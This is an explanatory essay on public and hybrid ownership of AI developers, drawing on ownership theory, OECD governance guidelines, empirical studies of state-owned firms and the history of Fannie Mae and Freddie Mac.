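# Governance of state-owned and hybrid public-private AI companies

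## Forms of public ownership and why ownership might matter

A state-owned enterprise is a company in which a state holds all the shares, or enough to control it. Governments have owned railways, post offices, oil producers and telephone networks this way for generations, and some now own companies that build AI systems or make the chips that run them. In 2026 American politicians, and OpenAI itself, proposed that the public also take shares in the largest private developers. These holdings and proposals raise the question of whether an AI company serves the public if the public owns it.

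The effect of public ownership depends largely on the rights that come with the shares. Ownership combines control rights, the power to make decisions through votes, board appointments and vetoes, with cash-flow rights, the claim on a company's profits and on the value of its shares. In the simplest company, each share carries one vote, so control is proportional to financial stake, but founders can separate the two. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, gives Meta as perhaps the most extreme case among AI developers. Anyone can buy its shares, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is controlling shareholder, chairman and chief executive. States can also separate these rights, holding either more or less control than their financial stake would normally carry.

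### The forms, from least control to most

A state with a passive minority stake collects dividends and gains when the share price rises, but it either lacks the votes to change anything or has agreed not to use them. A golden share lets the state veto certain decisions or name a director, but it is often tiny or has no economic value, so nearly all the profit goes to other shareholders. Public-interest directors, whom a public authority appoints to represent the public, take part in every board decision, but the other directors can outvote them if they are a minority. A state with a majority holding in a listed company, meaning one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, can normally elect the board, but the directors must also respect the interests of private shareholders. Under full ownership, the state is the only shareholder, and how much ministers intervene in the company depends on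 the law and their own restraint.

This order is rough. A veto over the sale of a company may matter more in a crisis than a third of the ordinary votes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) therefore judges control by the facts of each case. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) counts a company as state-owned if the state has most of the votes or an equivalent degree of influence by other means, such as the power to appoint most of the directors or the chief executive. Whether a golden share meets this test depends on the powers attached to it. The same is true of a minority stake, which can amount to control when backed by a shareholders' agreement. Genuine regulation normally does not count as control, however much it constrains a company.

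Public benefit corporations (private companies whose charters name a social purpose) and companies controlled by private foundations are not publicly owned, whatever their stated mission.

### Owning AI to share the gains, and owning it to control it

Furendal, a political theorist at Stockholm University, sorts the reasons people want public ownership of AI into those about justice (who receives the money) and those about democracy (who makes the decisions).

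The argument from justice starts from the fact that AI models get much of their power from text, images and records that millions of people produced, mostly without thinking of AI. Paying each person separately would not work well, because one person's data is worth almost nothing until a company combines it with everyone else's, and because people who accepted old terms of service could not have known what they were signing away. Furendal therefore prefers to treat the data as a commons, so that companies that fence it off owe compensation to the people who shared it, much as Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that private landowners owed something to everybody else. One objection is that data, unlike land, does not run out, because a company that copies the internet leaves it there for the next company. Furendal replies that the first developers used the data when it was unusually cheap and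 plentiful, an opportunity that later developers will not have.

Even if the reply succeeds, the argument shows only that companies owe the public money, which Furendal concedes a tax could collect. He sees two further advantages in shares. First, a public fund of shares would grow as the automating companies grew, even as automation moved income from wages to capital and so reduced the income taxes that pay for welfare states. Second, people tend to resent taxes as a taking of what is theirs, but a dividend from a public fund is income from property they own. The second advantage is more political than economic, but it may explain why proposals for public shareholding attract politicians who would hesitate to propose a new tax.

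The argument from democracy requires more than sharing profits, because it concerns who controls AI development. A handful of executives decide what kinds of AI to build, and no electorate gave them that authority. Voters can influence them through legislation, but Furendal worries that the largest developers may become powerful enough to shape that legislation, by lobbying or by deterring governments from trying some policies. He finds the case for collective ownership strongest when private control threatens the institutions that are supposed to keep it in check.

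Furendal does not fully resolve one difficulty with this last step, which is that a government too weak to regulate a company may also be too weak to acquire it or to direct it afterwards. He does recognise two other limits. In an undemocratic state, a small political elite can use "collective" ownership for its own benefit. And if the United States nationalised its AI companies, most of the world's population would have no more say than before.

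The two groups of reasons call for different instruments. A fund that holds non-voting shares in every AI company would address the argument from justice but not the argument from democracy, and a golden share would do the reverse. Supporters of a proposal often cite both aims, so anyone assessing it needs to know which one it serves.

### From the citizen to the manager

Even when a state holds control rights, the citizens who are the final owners do not exercise them. They elect a legislature, the legislature oversees a ministry, the ministry votes the shares and appoints a board, and the board appoints the managers who run the company. In economists' terms, each link in this chain connects a principal, who gives a task, to an agent, who carries it out. At each link, the agent knows more than the principal and has its own interests. The OECD regards this long chain, with its remote principals,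 as the most basic difficulty in governing state companies. Large private companies also have a chain, from shareholders to board to managers, but it is shorter, and shareholders who dislike the results can sell their shares, which citizens cannot do.

State-owned companies also often lack two threats that keep private managers alert, takeover and bankruptcy. No rival can buy a badly run company if the state refuses to sell its shares, and bankruptcy is unlikely if the state will pay the debts. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described the second problem in a 1980 study of centrally planned economies and named it the soft budget constraint. According to the article *The Soft Budget Constraint*, it arises when a government or a company's creditors bail out an enterprise that looks unprofitable, so that its budget expands whenever it nears failure. Expecting a rescue does more harm than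 the rescue itself, because managers who count on help have less reason to avoid losses. State ownership makes a rescue easier to expect, but creditors can also bail out a private company, and a government might rescue a private AI developer it considered indispensable even if it owned no shares.

Each group in the chain of control over a state-owned company adds its own goals. A finance ministry wants dividends, an industry ministry wants domestic suppliers, a defence ministry wants capability and secrecy, and members of parliament want jobs in their districts. A manager with four goals can excuse failing at one by pointing to another. According to the OECD, unclear or contradictory reasons for ownership tend to make governments either too passive, which leaves insiders free to serve themselves, or too ready to interfere in decisions that belong to the company.

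Either error makes capture possible, meaning the use of a public body or company to benefit rulers, managers, an industry or another narrow group. Capture can be obvious, as when a minister puts relatives on the payroll or steers contracts to friends. But customers may see only attentive service when a company whose unions or suppliers have influence with the government employs too many people and pays them above the market rate at taxpayers' expense.

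A further conflict arises because the state also writes and enforces the rules. Luther Lie, a corporate lawyer, focuses on this conflict in *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance*, a 2026 commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Lie argues that a government that is both shareholder and regulator has to keep political aims from overwhelming commercial judgement. In AI, the state's financial interest could also weaken its regulation. If a ministry owns a tenth of a developer, the treasury loses money each time a safety regulator delays one of that developer's models. Lie mentions that the American government required Nvidia and AMD to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip exports. This arrangement involves no shareholding, but it also gives the government a financial reason to allow the exports.

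### A model of when ownership matters

A government can leave a company in private hands and specify in a contract or regulation what it must do. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Proper Scope of Government* that if a contract could cover every eventuality, a government would get the same result from a private contractor as from its own employees. Ownership matters because contracts are incomplete. When something unforeseen happens, the owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which economists call residual control rights. Hart and his coauthors had prisons, schools and hospitals in mind, but they note that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, which extends the idea to regulated private companies.

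In their model one manager runs a facility, say a prison, and the government is the only customer. The manager can put effort *e* into finding ways to cut costs. This saves an amount *c(e)* but lowers quality, and the loss to society is *b(e)*. The manager can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which is worth *β(i)* after its own costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The manager and the government can both observe the results, but neither could prove them to a court, so no enforceable contract can reward or forbid them. Society as a whole gains

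*c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

This sum is largest when one more unit of each kind of effort adds as much value as it costs. That means *c′ − b′ = 1* and *β′ = 1*, where a prime marks the change from one more unit of effort.

A private owner maximises its own gain rather than that sum. The private manager needs nobody's permission to cut costs and so keeps all of *c(e)*, while the public bears the harm *b(e)*. But the government pays for a quality improvement only if the two sides agree on a new price, and Hart and colleagues assume that they split the gain equally. The private manager therefore maximises *c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i*, setting *c′ = 1* and *β′/2 = 1*, and puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality.

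A public manager needs the government's approval for any change. The government will weigh the harm against the saving, so *b(e)* now enters the bargain. But the government can also replace the manager and keep part of the benefit of their ideas. Only a share *λ* of the gain depends on keeping that manager, who receives half of that share. The conditions become *(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1* and *(λ/2)β′ = 1*. The public manager therefore has no reason to damage quality for the sake of savings, but also has little incentive to work on savings or quality improvements.

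A numerical example with *c = 4√e*, *β = 4√i* and *λ = 0.5* illustrates the trade-off by comparing moderate harm from cost-cutting, *b = 2√e*, with severe harm, *b = 3.5√e*.

| Harm from cost-cutting | Who decides | Savings | Harm | Quality gain | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b = 2√e* | Social optimum | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| *b = 2√e* | Private owner | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
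| *b = 2√e* | Public manager | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| *b = 3.5√e* | Social optimum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| *b = 3.5√e* | Private owner | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| *b = 3.5√e* | Public manager | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The private owner behaves identically in both cases, because the harm appears nowhere in the private owner's calculation. When cost-cutting does moderate harm, the private owner's greater energy is worth having. When it does severe harm, the damage and the effort eat up everything, and a sluggish public manager does better. With these functions the two forms tie when *b* is about *2.5√e*. (Hart and colleagues give no numerical example, and they assume that harm rises at least in proportion to effort, which a square root does not. The square roots keep the arithmetic short.)

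So which form of ownership is better depends mainly on how much harm cost-cutting does in ways that no contract can forbid, and also on the public manager's incentives. If *λ* is 1, meaning the government cannot do without its manager, public ownership yields about 3.8 in the moderate case and beats private ownership there too. Neither form ever reaches the optimum. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

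Hart and colleagues applied the model to American prisons, where private operators were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. In Tennessee, a state evaluation recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months at a private prison, against 21 and 51 at two public ones, though the evaluators thought different reporting habits might explain some of the gap. A riot broke out in 1995 at an immigration detention centre in New Jersey whose contractor had hired former warehouse guards and skimped on their training. The economists admit that this evidence is limited, but it fits the severe case, in which the contractor saves money on staff, the contract does not clearly exclude the resulting harm, and public ownership would sacrifice few quality innovations. They favoured private provision for rubbish collection and weapons manufacture, because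 a careless refuse company does little lasting damage and a buyer can specify in a contract how a weapon must perform.

An AI company does not closely match any of these cases. A government can specify an AI model's measurable performance in a contract, as it can for a weapon, and innovation matters a great deal. Both points favour private ownership. But other things are hard to specify in advance, such as how long to keep testing a system that has passed its tests, or how many people to assign to looking for faults that nobody has thought of yet. Saving money on these is the kind of cost-cutting that can cause harm in Hart and colleagues' economic model. Their propositions also gave no clear answer for schools, where the possible harm and the value of innovation were both large.

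In the model, a form of ownership matters only through the control it gives the state. A state with a passive minority stake receives part of the savings from a harmful cost cut but has no power to refuse the cut.

### What the model leaves out

The main model assumes a benevolent government that wants what society wants. Hart and colleagues briefly drop this assumption. A corrupt politician will sell a public facility too readily, since a buyer who expects future profits can pay a larger bribe than a manager whom the next official might dismiss. A politician who relies on patronage will keep too much in public hands, because a public payroll is a convenient way to reward supporters. They conclude that a reformer has to know whether corruption or patronage is the worse problem locally. They do not model a government that wants control of the facility in order to use it against opponents or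 to stay in office. This omission may be tolerable for prisons, but it is serious for a technology useful for surveillance, propaganda and war, because public ownership would give the right to approve or refuse every change to the officials the public most needs to restrain.

Their discussion of the armed forces raises a related problem. A private company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, or even to use them, unless the government paid. A general could try this too, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, while it must wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a contractor, and by then it might be too late. If AI systems came to resemble weapons in this respect, the argument would favour public control whatever the effect on costs. The argument again assumes that citizens can trust the government with the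 weapons.

Two other simplifications matter for AI. The government is the only customer in the model, while AI companies compete to sell to millions of people. A developer would lose business over faults that its customers notice, though not over harm to outsiders. Hart and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that no cost cut does more damage than it saves, but a cut that led to a large-scale AI accident would do so.

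### What the OECD asks of governments

The OECD's Guidelines, first issued in 2005, cover what a state should do once it is an owner. They are based on the idea that officials who exercise ownership rights hold them as trustees for the public. The OECD takes no position on whether an activity should be in public or private hands. Its member governments adopted the current version of the Guidelines in May 2024.

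A government should first state why it owns each company and tie any public policy goal to the company's main line of business. It should publish these reasons and goals, review them regularly, and consider whether regulation, a tax, a subsidy or a public agency would work better. The OECD's list of usual reasons includes public services, natural monopolies, and strategic aims such as keeping an industry under national ownership. Most arguments for owning an AI company would fall under strategic aims, which are the least clearly defined of these reasons and the easiest to interpret broadly.

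The OECD also wants governments to separate ownership of state companies from market regulation. Ideally, one central body would hold the shares of all state companies, vote at their meetings and answer to the legislature, while other officials would write and enforce the rules of the market. The Guidelines caution that concentrating so much corporate power in one office carries risks where the rule of law is weak.

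The third demand is for independent boards, with the power to appoint and remove the chief executive. Politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not sit on its board, and should wait a fixed period after leaving office before joining one. Appointments and removals should not follow the electoral calendar, and it is good practice to have an independent chair. The OECD also holds that directors should not represent particular constituencies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a public-interest director. In its view, a government that wants something from a company should set the goal openly as an owner and let the board pursue it.

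These recommendations are not binding, and the OECD acknowledges that governments differ widely in how far they follow them. They also suit one of Furendal's aims better than the other. A state that keeps its distance from the board can still collect all its dividends, but it gives up much of the day-to-day influence over AI that advocates of democratic control want from ownership.

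## Statistical comparisons of state, mixed and private firms

The contract model predicts how managers will behave under each kind of owner, and the OECD's Guidelines describe how a state should behave as an owner, but neither shows how the many existing state-owned companies have performed. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) counts 126 state-owned enterprises among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, up from 34 in 2000 and 102 in 2017. Eighty-six of them are Chinese, so the rise may reflect China's economic growth as much as any new support for public ownership elsewhere.

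The OECD took its figures from *Fortune* magazine's Global 500 list, and the totals allow a crude comparison of profitability. The 126 state-owned companies earned about 5.9 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, while the other 374 earned about 7.6 cents. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi national oil company, earned about 26 cents, and without it the state-owned average falls to 4.9 cents. The comparison does not separate the effect of ownership from that of industry. Aramco's profits reflect its oil fields, and many of the Chinese companies on the list are in low-profit industries such as steel and construction.

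### Why raw comparisons mislead

States do not pick companies at random, and their reasons for owning a company often affect its results, a problem economists call selection. Some state companies are monopolies, such as electricity grids, whose profits may be high because they have no competitors or low because the government holds down the price. Others were failing when the state stepped in. The OECD notes that in financial crises and during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments took stakes in heavily indebted carmakers, financial institutions and airlines. Their losses count against state ownership even though private owners ran up the debts. A third group has duties that no private company would accept unpaid, such as delivering letters to remote villages at the standard price.

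In *From State to Market* (2001), a survey of privatisation research, Megginson and Netter point out that suitable private companies for comparison are hard to find and may not exist in some developing economies. Researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure, such as size, industry and market share. Better designs compare the same customer's dealings with both kinds of company, follow companies as their owners change, or use cases in which the state became an owner for reasons unrelated to the business. Comparing a company before and after its sale is not enough, because a government that wants a good price may sell its healthiest companies first.

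Profit is also a questionable measure of performance for a company under orders to do something unprofitable. Megginson and Netter focus on efficiency and mostly leave out the distribution of the gains, which is half of what Furendal wants public ownership to change.

### Profit and productivity

In *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments*, Boardman and Vining (1989) tried to exclude the effects of monopoly. They compared private, state-owned and mixed firms among the 500 largest companies outside the United States in 1983, using four measures of profitability and two of efficiency. According to Megginson and Netter's summary, both state-owned and mixed companies did significantly worse than private ones, and mixed companies were no more profitable than fully state-owned ones. If this held generally, bringing private shareholders into a state company would add little discipline.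 But the data cover only one year, so if a government had rescued a steelmaker in 1981, the steelmaker's losses in 1983 would have counted as evidence against public ownership.

The same two economists studied Canada's 500 largest non-financial companies using 1986 data, adjusting for size and market share. Private companies again did best, but this time mixed companies outperformed state-owned ones. This second finding is based on 93 mixed companies and only 12 state-owned ones. Megginson and Netter also report two studies from Asia. In India between 1973 and 1989, Majumdar found average efficiency scores of 0.975 for private companies, 0.912 for mixed ones and 0.638 for state-owned ones. Among 825 listed Chinese companies in 1998, Tian found that a company's value generally fell as the state's share grew but rose again once that share passed 45 percent.

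These results do not support any general rule about mixed companies, partly because the category is so broad. It can include companies in which the state owns a few percent of the shares and has no influence, as well as companies in which it owns just under half and names the chairman.

A study of airlines deals better with selection. Ehrlich and colleagues (1994) followed 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983, some of which changed owners. They controlled for each airline's fixed characteristics, so a permanent handicap such as a small home market would not distort the comparison between types of owner. They estimated that moving from full state ownership to full private ownership would raise productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percent a year in the long run, which compounds to a gain of 17 to 22 percent over a decade. The short-run effect was ambiguous, and a partial sale made little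 difference even in the long run. With only 23 airlines, a few unusual ones could shift the estimate.

The closest thing to an experiment comes from the Second World War, when the American government seized property belonging to enemy nationals and became part-owner of a number of companies. Kole and Mulherin (1997) studied 17 of them. The government acquired the shares because of who owned them, not because the companies were failing or had public duties, so selection bias is much less of a concern. Board members changed unusually often, but managers stayed in place, and the companies performed no differently from private ones. Seventeen companies are too few to rule out a modest difference, and a government that acquired shares this way may have had fewer political plans for the companies than one that set out to nationalise them. Still, the study design with the least selection bias found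 no penalty for government ownership, which is a difficulty for critics of public ownership.

Pinto, Belka and Krajewski (1993) found other contrary evidence in Poland, where state companies performed significantly better in the three years after the reforms of January 1990. The reforms freed prices and opened markets but left these companies in state hands. They improved mostly because banks lent more strictly and the government convinced them that it would not rescue them, which hardened the soft budget constraint.

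Overall, the older literature still favours private ownership. Megginson and Netter conclude that privatised companies become more efficient and more profitable in most settings. *Performance of Government- and Privately-owned Corporations* (Picot and Kaulmann, 1989) cites an earlier tally of 48 studies, of which 40 found that state producers performed worse, five found no significant difference and three found that state producers had lower costs. This tally is less decisive than it looks, because if most of the studies compared unlike companies, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

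Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues (2009) sorted studies of the formerly communist economies by statistical method and gave more attention to the credible ones, rather than simply counting them. In Central Europe, they found that privatisation mostly had a positive effect and that sales to foreign owners had a larger one. The effect of a sale therefore depended on who the new owner was, which a comparison of state and private firms hides.

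### Party influence in Italian banks

A state company may earn low profits because it serves the public, because its managers have weak incentives, or because politicians use it to reward their supporters. Profit figures alone do not show which explanation is right. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, tried to tell these explanations apart by looking at individual loans instead of profits.

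Italy suited the purpose because state-owned banks held 58 percent of the country's bank assets in 1995 and political parties openly divided the top jobs among themselves. Until 1993, a parliamentary commission appointed the banks' leaders, and parties held seats on it in proportion to their strength. The commission filled 131 posts in three meetings at the end of 1992.

Sapienza used loan records from 85 banks for 1991 to 1995. She matched each loan from a state-owned bank with a comparable loan from a private bank in the same year. In 88 percent of the pairs, the same company had credit lines at both banks. In the rest, she matched companies of similar size with the same industry, region and credit score. This matching controls for the possibility that state banks have riskier customers, since most pairs compare loans to the same company.

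The state-owned banks' interest rates were 0.23 percentage points (23 basis points) lower before any adjustment, and 0.44 points lower once Sapienza allowed for differences between the banks, such as size and the share of bad loans. On a loan of one million euros, the adjusted difference comes to 4,400 euros a year.

The companies that got cheap loans from public banks already had private credit, and on average they used less than 14 percent of what private banks had offered them. The discounts therefore can't be explained as a public bank's effort to serve businesses that private banks turn away. Large companies received bigger discounts than small ones. Companies in the poorer south also received bigger discounts than those in the north, which fits regional development policy as well as it fits patronage.

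To separate these two, Sapienza used newspaper reports to identify the chairman's party at 36 state-owned banks and compared it with election results in each borrower's province. Borrowers paid lower interest rates where the chairman's party was stronger. Her strongest test compared the same national bank's loans in different provinces. A bank with a Christian Democrat chairman charged 12.5 basis points less in Avellino, where the party took 52 percent of the vote, than in Bolzano, where the affiliated party's share was as low as 7 percent. Because the bank is the same in both provinces, its general inefficiency or generosity cannot explain the gap.

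Sapienza concludes that only political motives fit all the results. The direction of the effect is hard to explain otherwise, but party strength accounts for only a small part of the cheap lending. Across all 36 banks, a typical difference in party strength (one standard deviation) moved the interest rate by 2 basis points, against an overall discount of 44. The study does not establish what explains the rest of the discount. It may have missed some favouritism, because Sapienza could see how a province voted but not which party a borrower supported. She also cautions that she did not observe the banks' whole loan portfolios, so she cannot rule out that they served social goals elsewhere. A comparison of loan prices would also miss other possible benefits of a state bank, such as a willingness to keep lending in a crisis.

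### Compliance with environmental law

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that regulators are less able to enforce rules against public bodies than against private firms, which is a version of the conflict between the state as owner and the state as rule-maker. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. A fine on a public body falls on the same public the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator will close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies also have political allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court rulings over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

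To see whether this pattern is general, Konisky and Teodoro collected US records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act (2000 to 2011) and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act (2010 to 2013). They compared public and private facilities of the same type, such as public hospitals with private ones, which removes the most obvious differences. They also adjusted for size, past violations, state, year, and the poverty, income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county.

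| Outcome | Public bodies compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| In breach of the Clean Air Act during the year | About 9 percent more often | Yes |
| "High-priority" violator of the Clean Air Act | About 20 percent more often | Yes |
| Drinking water: health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Drinking water: testing and reporting violations | 29 percent more | Yes |
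| Any punitive action after a Clean Air Act breach | About 1 percent less likely | No |
| Financial penalty after a Clean Air Act breach | About 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | About 3 percent less likely | No |

The evidence that public bodies break the rules more often is fairly consistent, though the absolute gaps are small. The gap is about one percentage point for the Clean Air Act, and it was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro extended the comparison to all large facilities. The evidence of lenient enforcement is weaker than their summary suggests, because only the result for fines is statistically robust. Selection may also explain some of the violations, since public hospitals and utilities are often providers of last resort and may work with older equipment or in harder conditions than county statistics capture.

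Most of the public bodies in the study were local agencies, such as municipal water departments, rather than companies with boards and shareholders. The results are therefore more relevant to how regulators deal with other public bodies than to corporate ownership. Konisky warned against using the study to argue for privatisation, which he said could bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), he suggested that stronger incentives and assistance for public agencies could also help.

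### State shareholders and environmental conduct

In *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, Hsu, Liang and Matos studied state ownership of listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. They found that state-owned companies responded more to environmental issues than other companies did. State-owned companies also engaged more with social issues, but their corporate governance was no better.

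Hsu and colleagues, in a 2017 version of the paper, addressed selection using the Copenhagen Accord, the international climate agreement of 2009. They compared how environmental performance changed after the accord at state-owned and other companies, and found that state-owned companies improved more. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups. The result still depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in parallel without the accord, which may not hold if state-owned companies are concentrated in energy and other heavy industries that faced several pressures at once.

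This could be consistent with the American results. Hsu and colleagues found the strongest effect in countries with weak environmental regulation, while Konisky and Teodoro studied a country that regulates air and water in detail. A government that lacks good rules, or cannot enforce them, may get some of what it wants by instructing the companies it owns. Where good rules already exist, state ownership may add little and make them harder to enforce. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two groups also studied very different organisations.

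In the 2017 version, the effect came from stakes that domestic governments held directly, not from those held by foreign states or sovereign wealth funds (state-owned funds that hold shares and other assets). This is consistent with conduct depending on control rights rather than on who receives the dividends. It also gives less reason to expect that a public investment fund will make companies behave better merely by holding their shares.

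Scattered state holdings may still have some value. In *The rise of common state ownership and corporate environmental performance*, Liu, Boubaker and colleagues (2025) linked state investors' holdings in several companies in the same industry to better environmental performance, more green innovation and higher profitability across that industry. The link was stronger in privately owned companies and in those whose chief executive or chairman had no political connections. Unlike the owner of a single company, such an investor has a reason to care about harm that one of its companies does to another. The association does not prove that common ownership caused the gains, because the investor may also have chosen industries that were already improving.

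Two studies of China suggest that "the state" is too broad a category of owner, even within a single country. *Government's green grip* compares Chinese companies under different levels of state control and finds that those under intermediate levels of government had better environmental performance than those under the most central or most local authorities. Liang and Langbein measured pollution itself and found that provinces where state companies were more dominant had lower sulphur dioxide emissions, but the effect was significant only in provinces with few corruption investigations. This result is hard to interpret because few investigations might mean little corruption or little effort to find it.

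### Applying the averages to AI

The evidence for private ownership comes mainly from industries unlike AI. *Public versus Private Ownership*, a review of theory and evidence, finds strong support for private ownership in competitive markets, but notes that it is hard to estimate how the same company would have done under the other kind of owner. Megginson and Netter likewise expect the largest gains from privatisation where markets work well, and smaller gains where there is little competition. They include harm to outsiders among the reasons markets fail. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and some of the possible harm would fall on people who are not their customers. Both facts weaken the case for applying results from airlines and manufacturers to AI, though they do not show that a state would do better.

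The airline estimates are harder to apply to AI because AI changes faster. Ehrlich and colleagues found clear harm from state ownership only in the long run, in an industry slow enough for an eleven-year study to make sense. An AI developer could lose its position after a few slow decisions, well before any long-run effect appeared. The study closest to frontier research in Megginson and Netter's survey is about Arctic exploration. Karpoff (2001) compared 35 government expeditions with 57 private ones between 1819 and 1909 and found that the private ones made more of the major discoveries, while most of the tragedies happened on government ones. The result held after statistical adjustment. It suggests that private explorers are not always more reckless, although a failed polar expedition harmed mainly its own crew.

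Training large models also takes a great deal of capital, and a state shareholder might help in raising it. *State ownership and corporate leverage around the world* covers almost 4 million companies in 89 countries and finds that state-owned companies generally carry less debt than comparable private ones, except among the largest companies. Consistent with this exception, Dewenter and Malatesta (2001) studied the 500 largest companies outside the United States in 1975, 1985 and 1995 and found significantly more debt in the state-owned ones. A leading AI developer would be among the largest companies. Lenders may lend generously to a very large state company because they expect the government to back it, so cheap financing for computing power could come with a soft budget constraint.

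The small number of AI developers is the hardest obstacle to overcome. An average over hundreds of companies is useful to a government that owns hundreds, because good and bad results partly cancel out, but a government with a stake in one or two AI companies would depend on how those particular companies turned out. Sapienza needed nearly 27,000 observations to measure a party effect of a few basis points, and no one will ever have a comparable sample of frontier AI developers. With so few companies, the terms of one charter or the choice of one chairman could matter more than the average effect of public ownership, and those details can be studied only in the histories of individual companies.

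## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: public charters and private shareholders

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac back most American home loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, each had a public charter, private shareholders and a few directors appointed by the President. A private AI developer with a stated public mission and public-interest directors would combine the same elements, so the history of the two companies is a useful test of how well those elements work together.

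Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and repackage them for investors, which gives the lenders money for new loans, according to *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026). They do not lend to home buyers themselves. The companies earn money in two ways. They can keep a mortgage, fund it by issuing bonds, and profit from the difference between the interest the homeowner pays and the interest they owe bondholders. Or they can pool many mortgages, sell investors claims on the pool, known as mortgage-backed securities, and charge a fee for guaranteeing payment if homeowners default. Keeping mortgages is riskier because the company can also lose money when interest rates change. Roughly 70 percent of American home loans now depend on the two companies, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026).

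### From public agency to private company

Fannie Mae began in 1938 as a government corporation. In 1968 Congress turned it into a shareholder-owned company, which took its borrowing off the federal budget. Freddie Mac began in 1970 as part of a system of federally chartered banks that lend to other lenders, and private investors became its owners in 1989. Americans call such companies government-sponsored enterprises, or GSEs.

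Their charters required them to keep money flowing into mortgages throughout the country, including mortgages for low- and moderate-income families, on which the companies could accept a reasonable but lower return. From the 1990s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also set goals for the share of their business that had to serve these families and underserved areas. In exchange, the companies paid no state or local income tax, were exempt from some of the rules and fees that apply to other issuers of securities, and had a small credit line at the Treasury.

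Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each had eighteen directors. Shareholders elected thirteen, and the President appointed five for one-year terms. The law reserved three of those five seats for people from homebuilding, mortgage lending and real estate, industries that gain when the companies buy more mortgages. The appointed seats therefore represented the companies' business partners at least as much as they represented taxpayers.

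### How an unwritten guarantee became profit

The law stated that the federal government did not guarantee the companies' debts, but investors assumed it would pay them anyway. Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, traced this belief to the special provisions in the companies' charters. Investors also had a precedent. The Heritage Foundation's *Fannie and Freddie* recounts that rising interest rates made Fannie Mae, by then a private company, insolvent in the early 1980s. Regulators let it keep operating, and a special tax provision helped it recover. The soft budget constraint therefore applied to a company in which the state owned no shares.

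Because lenders expected a government rescue, the companies could borrow more cheaply than banks of similar strength. They used the money to buy mortgages, and competition for those mortgages pushed down the rates that home buyers paid. But few other companies could borrow on such terms, so competition did not force them to pass on all of the savings, and the rest went to their shareholders and managers.

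In *Federal Subsidies for the Housing GSEs*, Crippen (2001) gave Congress the CBO's estimates of how much the companies saved and how much of that reached home buyers. The companies saved 0.41 percentage points a year on their bonds and 0.30 points on their mortgage-backed securities. Home buyers' rates fell by 0.25 points in either case, leaving the companies 0.16 points on bonds and 0.05 points on securities. On a $200,000 mortgage, these rates give the following yearly amounts.

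| What the company did with the mortgage | Subsidy | Home buyer's part | Company's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept it and issued bonds | $820 | $500 | $320 |
| Sold it as mortgage-backed securities | $600 | $500 | $100 |

The company kept about three times as much of the subsidy when it held the mortgage itself, but the home buyer gained nothing extra. The subsidy therefore rewarded the riskier approach. Crippen thought this might help explain why the two companies had been relying more on debt.

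The CBO valued the total subsidy to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2000 at $10.6 billion, mostly the present value of future savings on securities that the companies added that year. Home buyers received $6.7 billion, and the companies kept $3.9 billion, or 37 percent. Each dollar of benefit to home buyers therefore took nearly $1.60 in federal subsidy.

The 37 percent is uncertain because it depends heavily on the CBO's estimate of the companies' borrowing advantage. The CBO estimated that advantage by comparing the companies' bonds with those of 70 large banks and similar firms. It estimated the home buyers' part separately, mainly from the gap in interest rates between ordinary mortgages and those too large for the two companies to buy, and assumed the companies kept the rest. Any error in the first estimate therefore changes the companies' part by the same amount. If the true advantage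 on bonds had been 0.33 percentage points instead of 0.41, the companies' part would have halved, from 0.16 to 0.08.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac objected that some of their advantage came from efficient management. The CBO had no evidence of how much, and attributed none of the advantage to management, which may have made its estimate too high. Other choices, such as assuming that the benefits would last only a short time, made the estimate too low. Fannie Mae also argued that competition forced the companies to pass on all of their benefits, since the two held only 22.7 percent of fixed-rate home mortgages. That figure left out the mortgages they had guaranteed and sold. The CBO included those mortgages, excluded loans outside the companies' market, and put their share at 71 percent or more.

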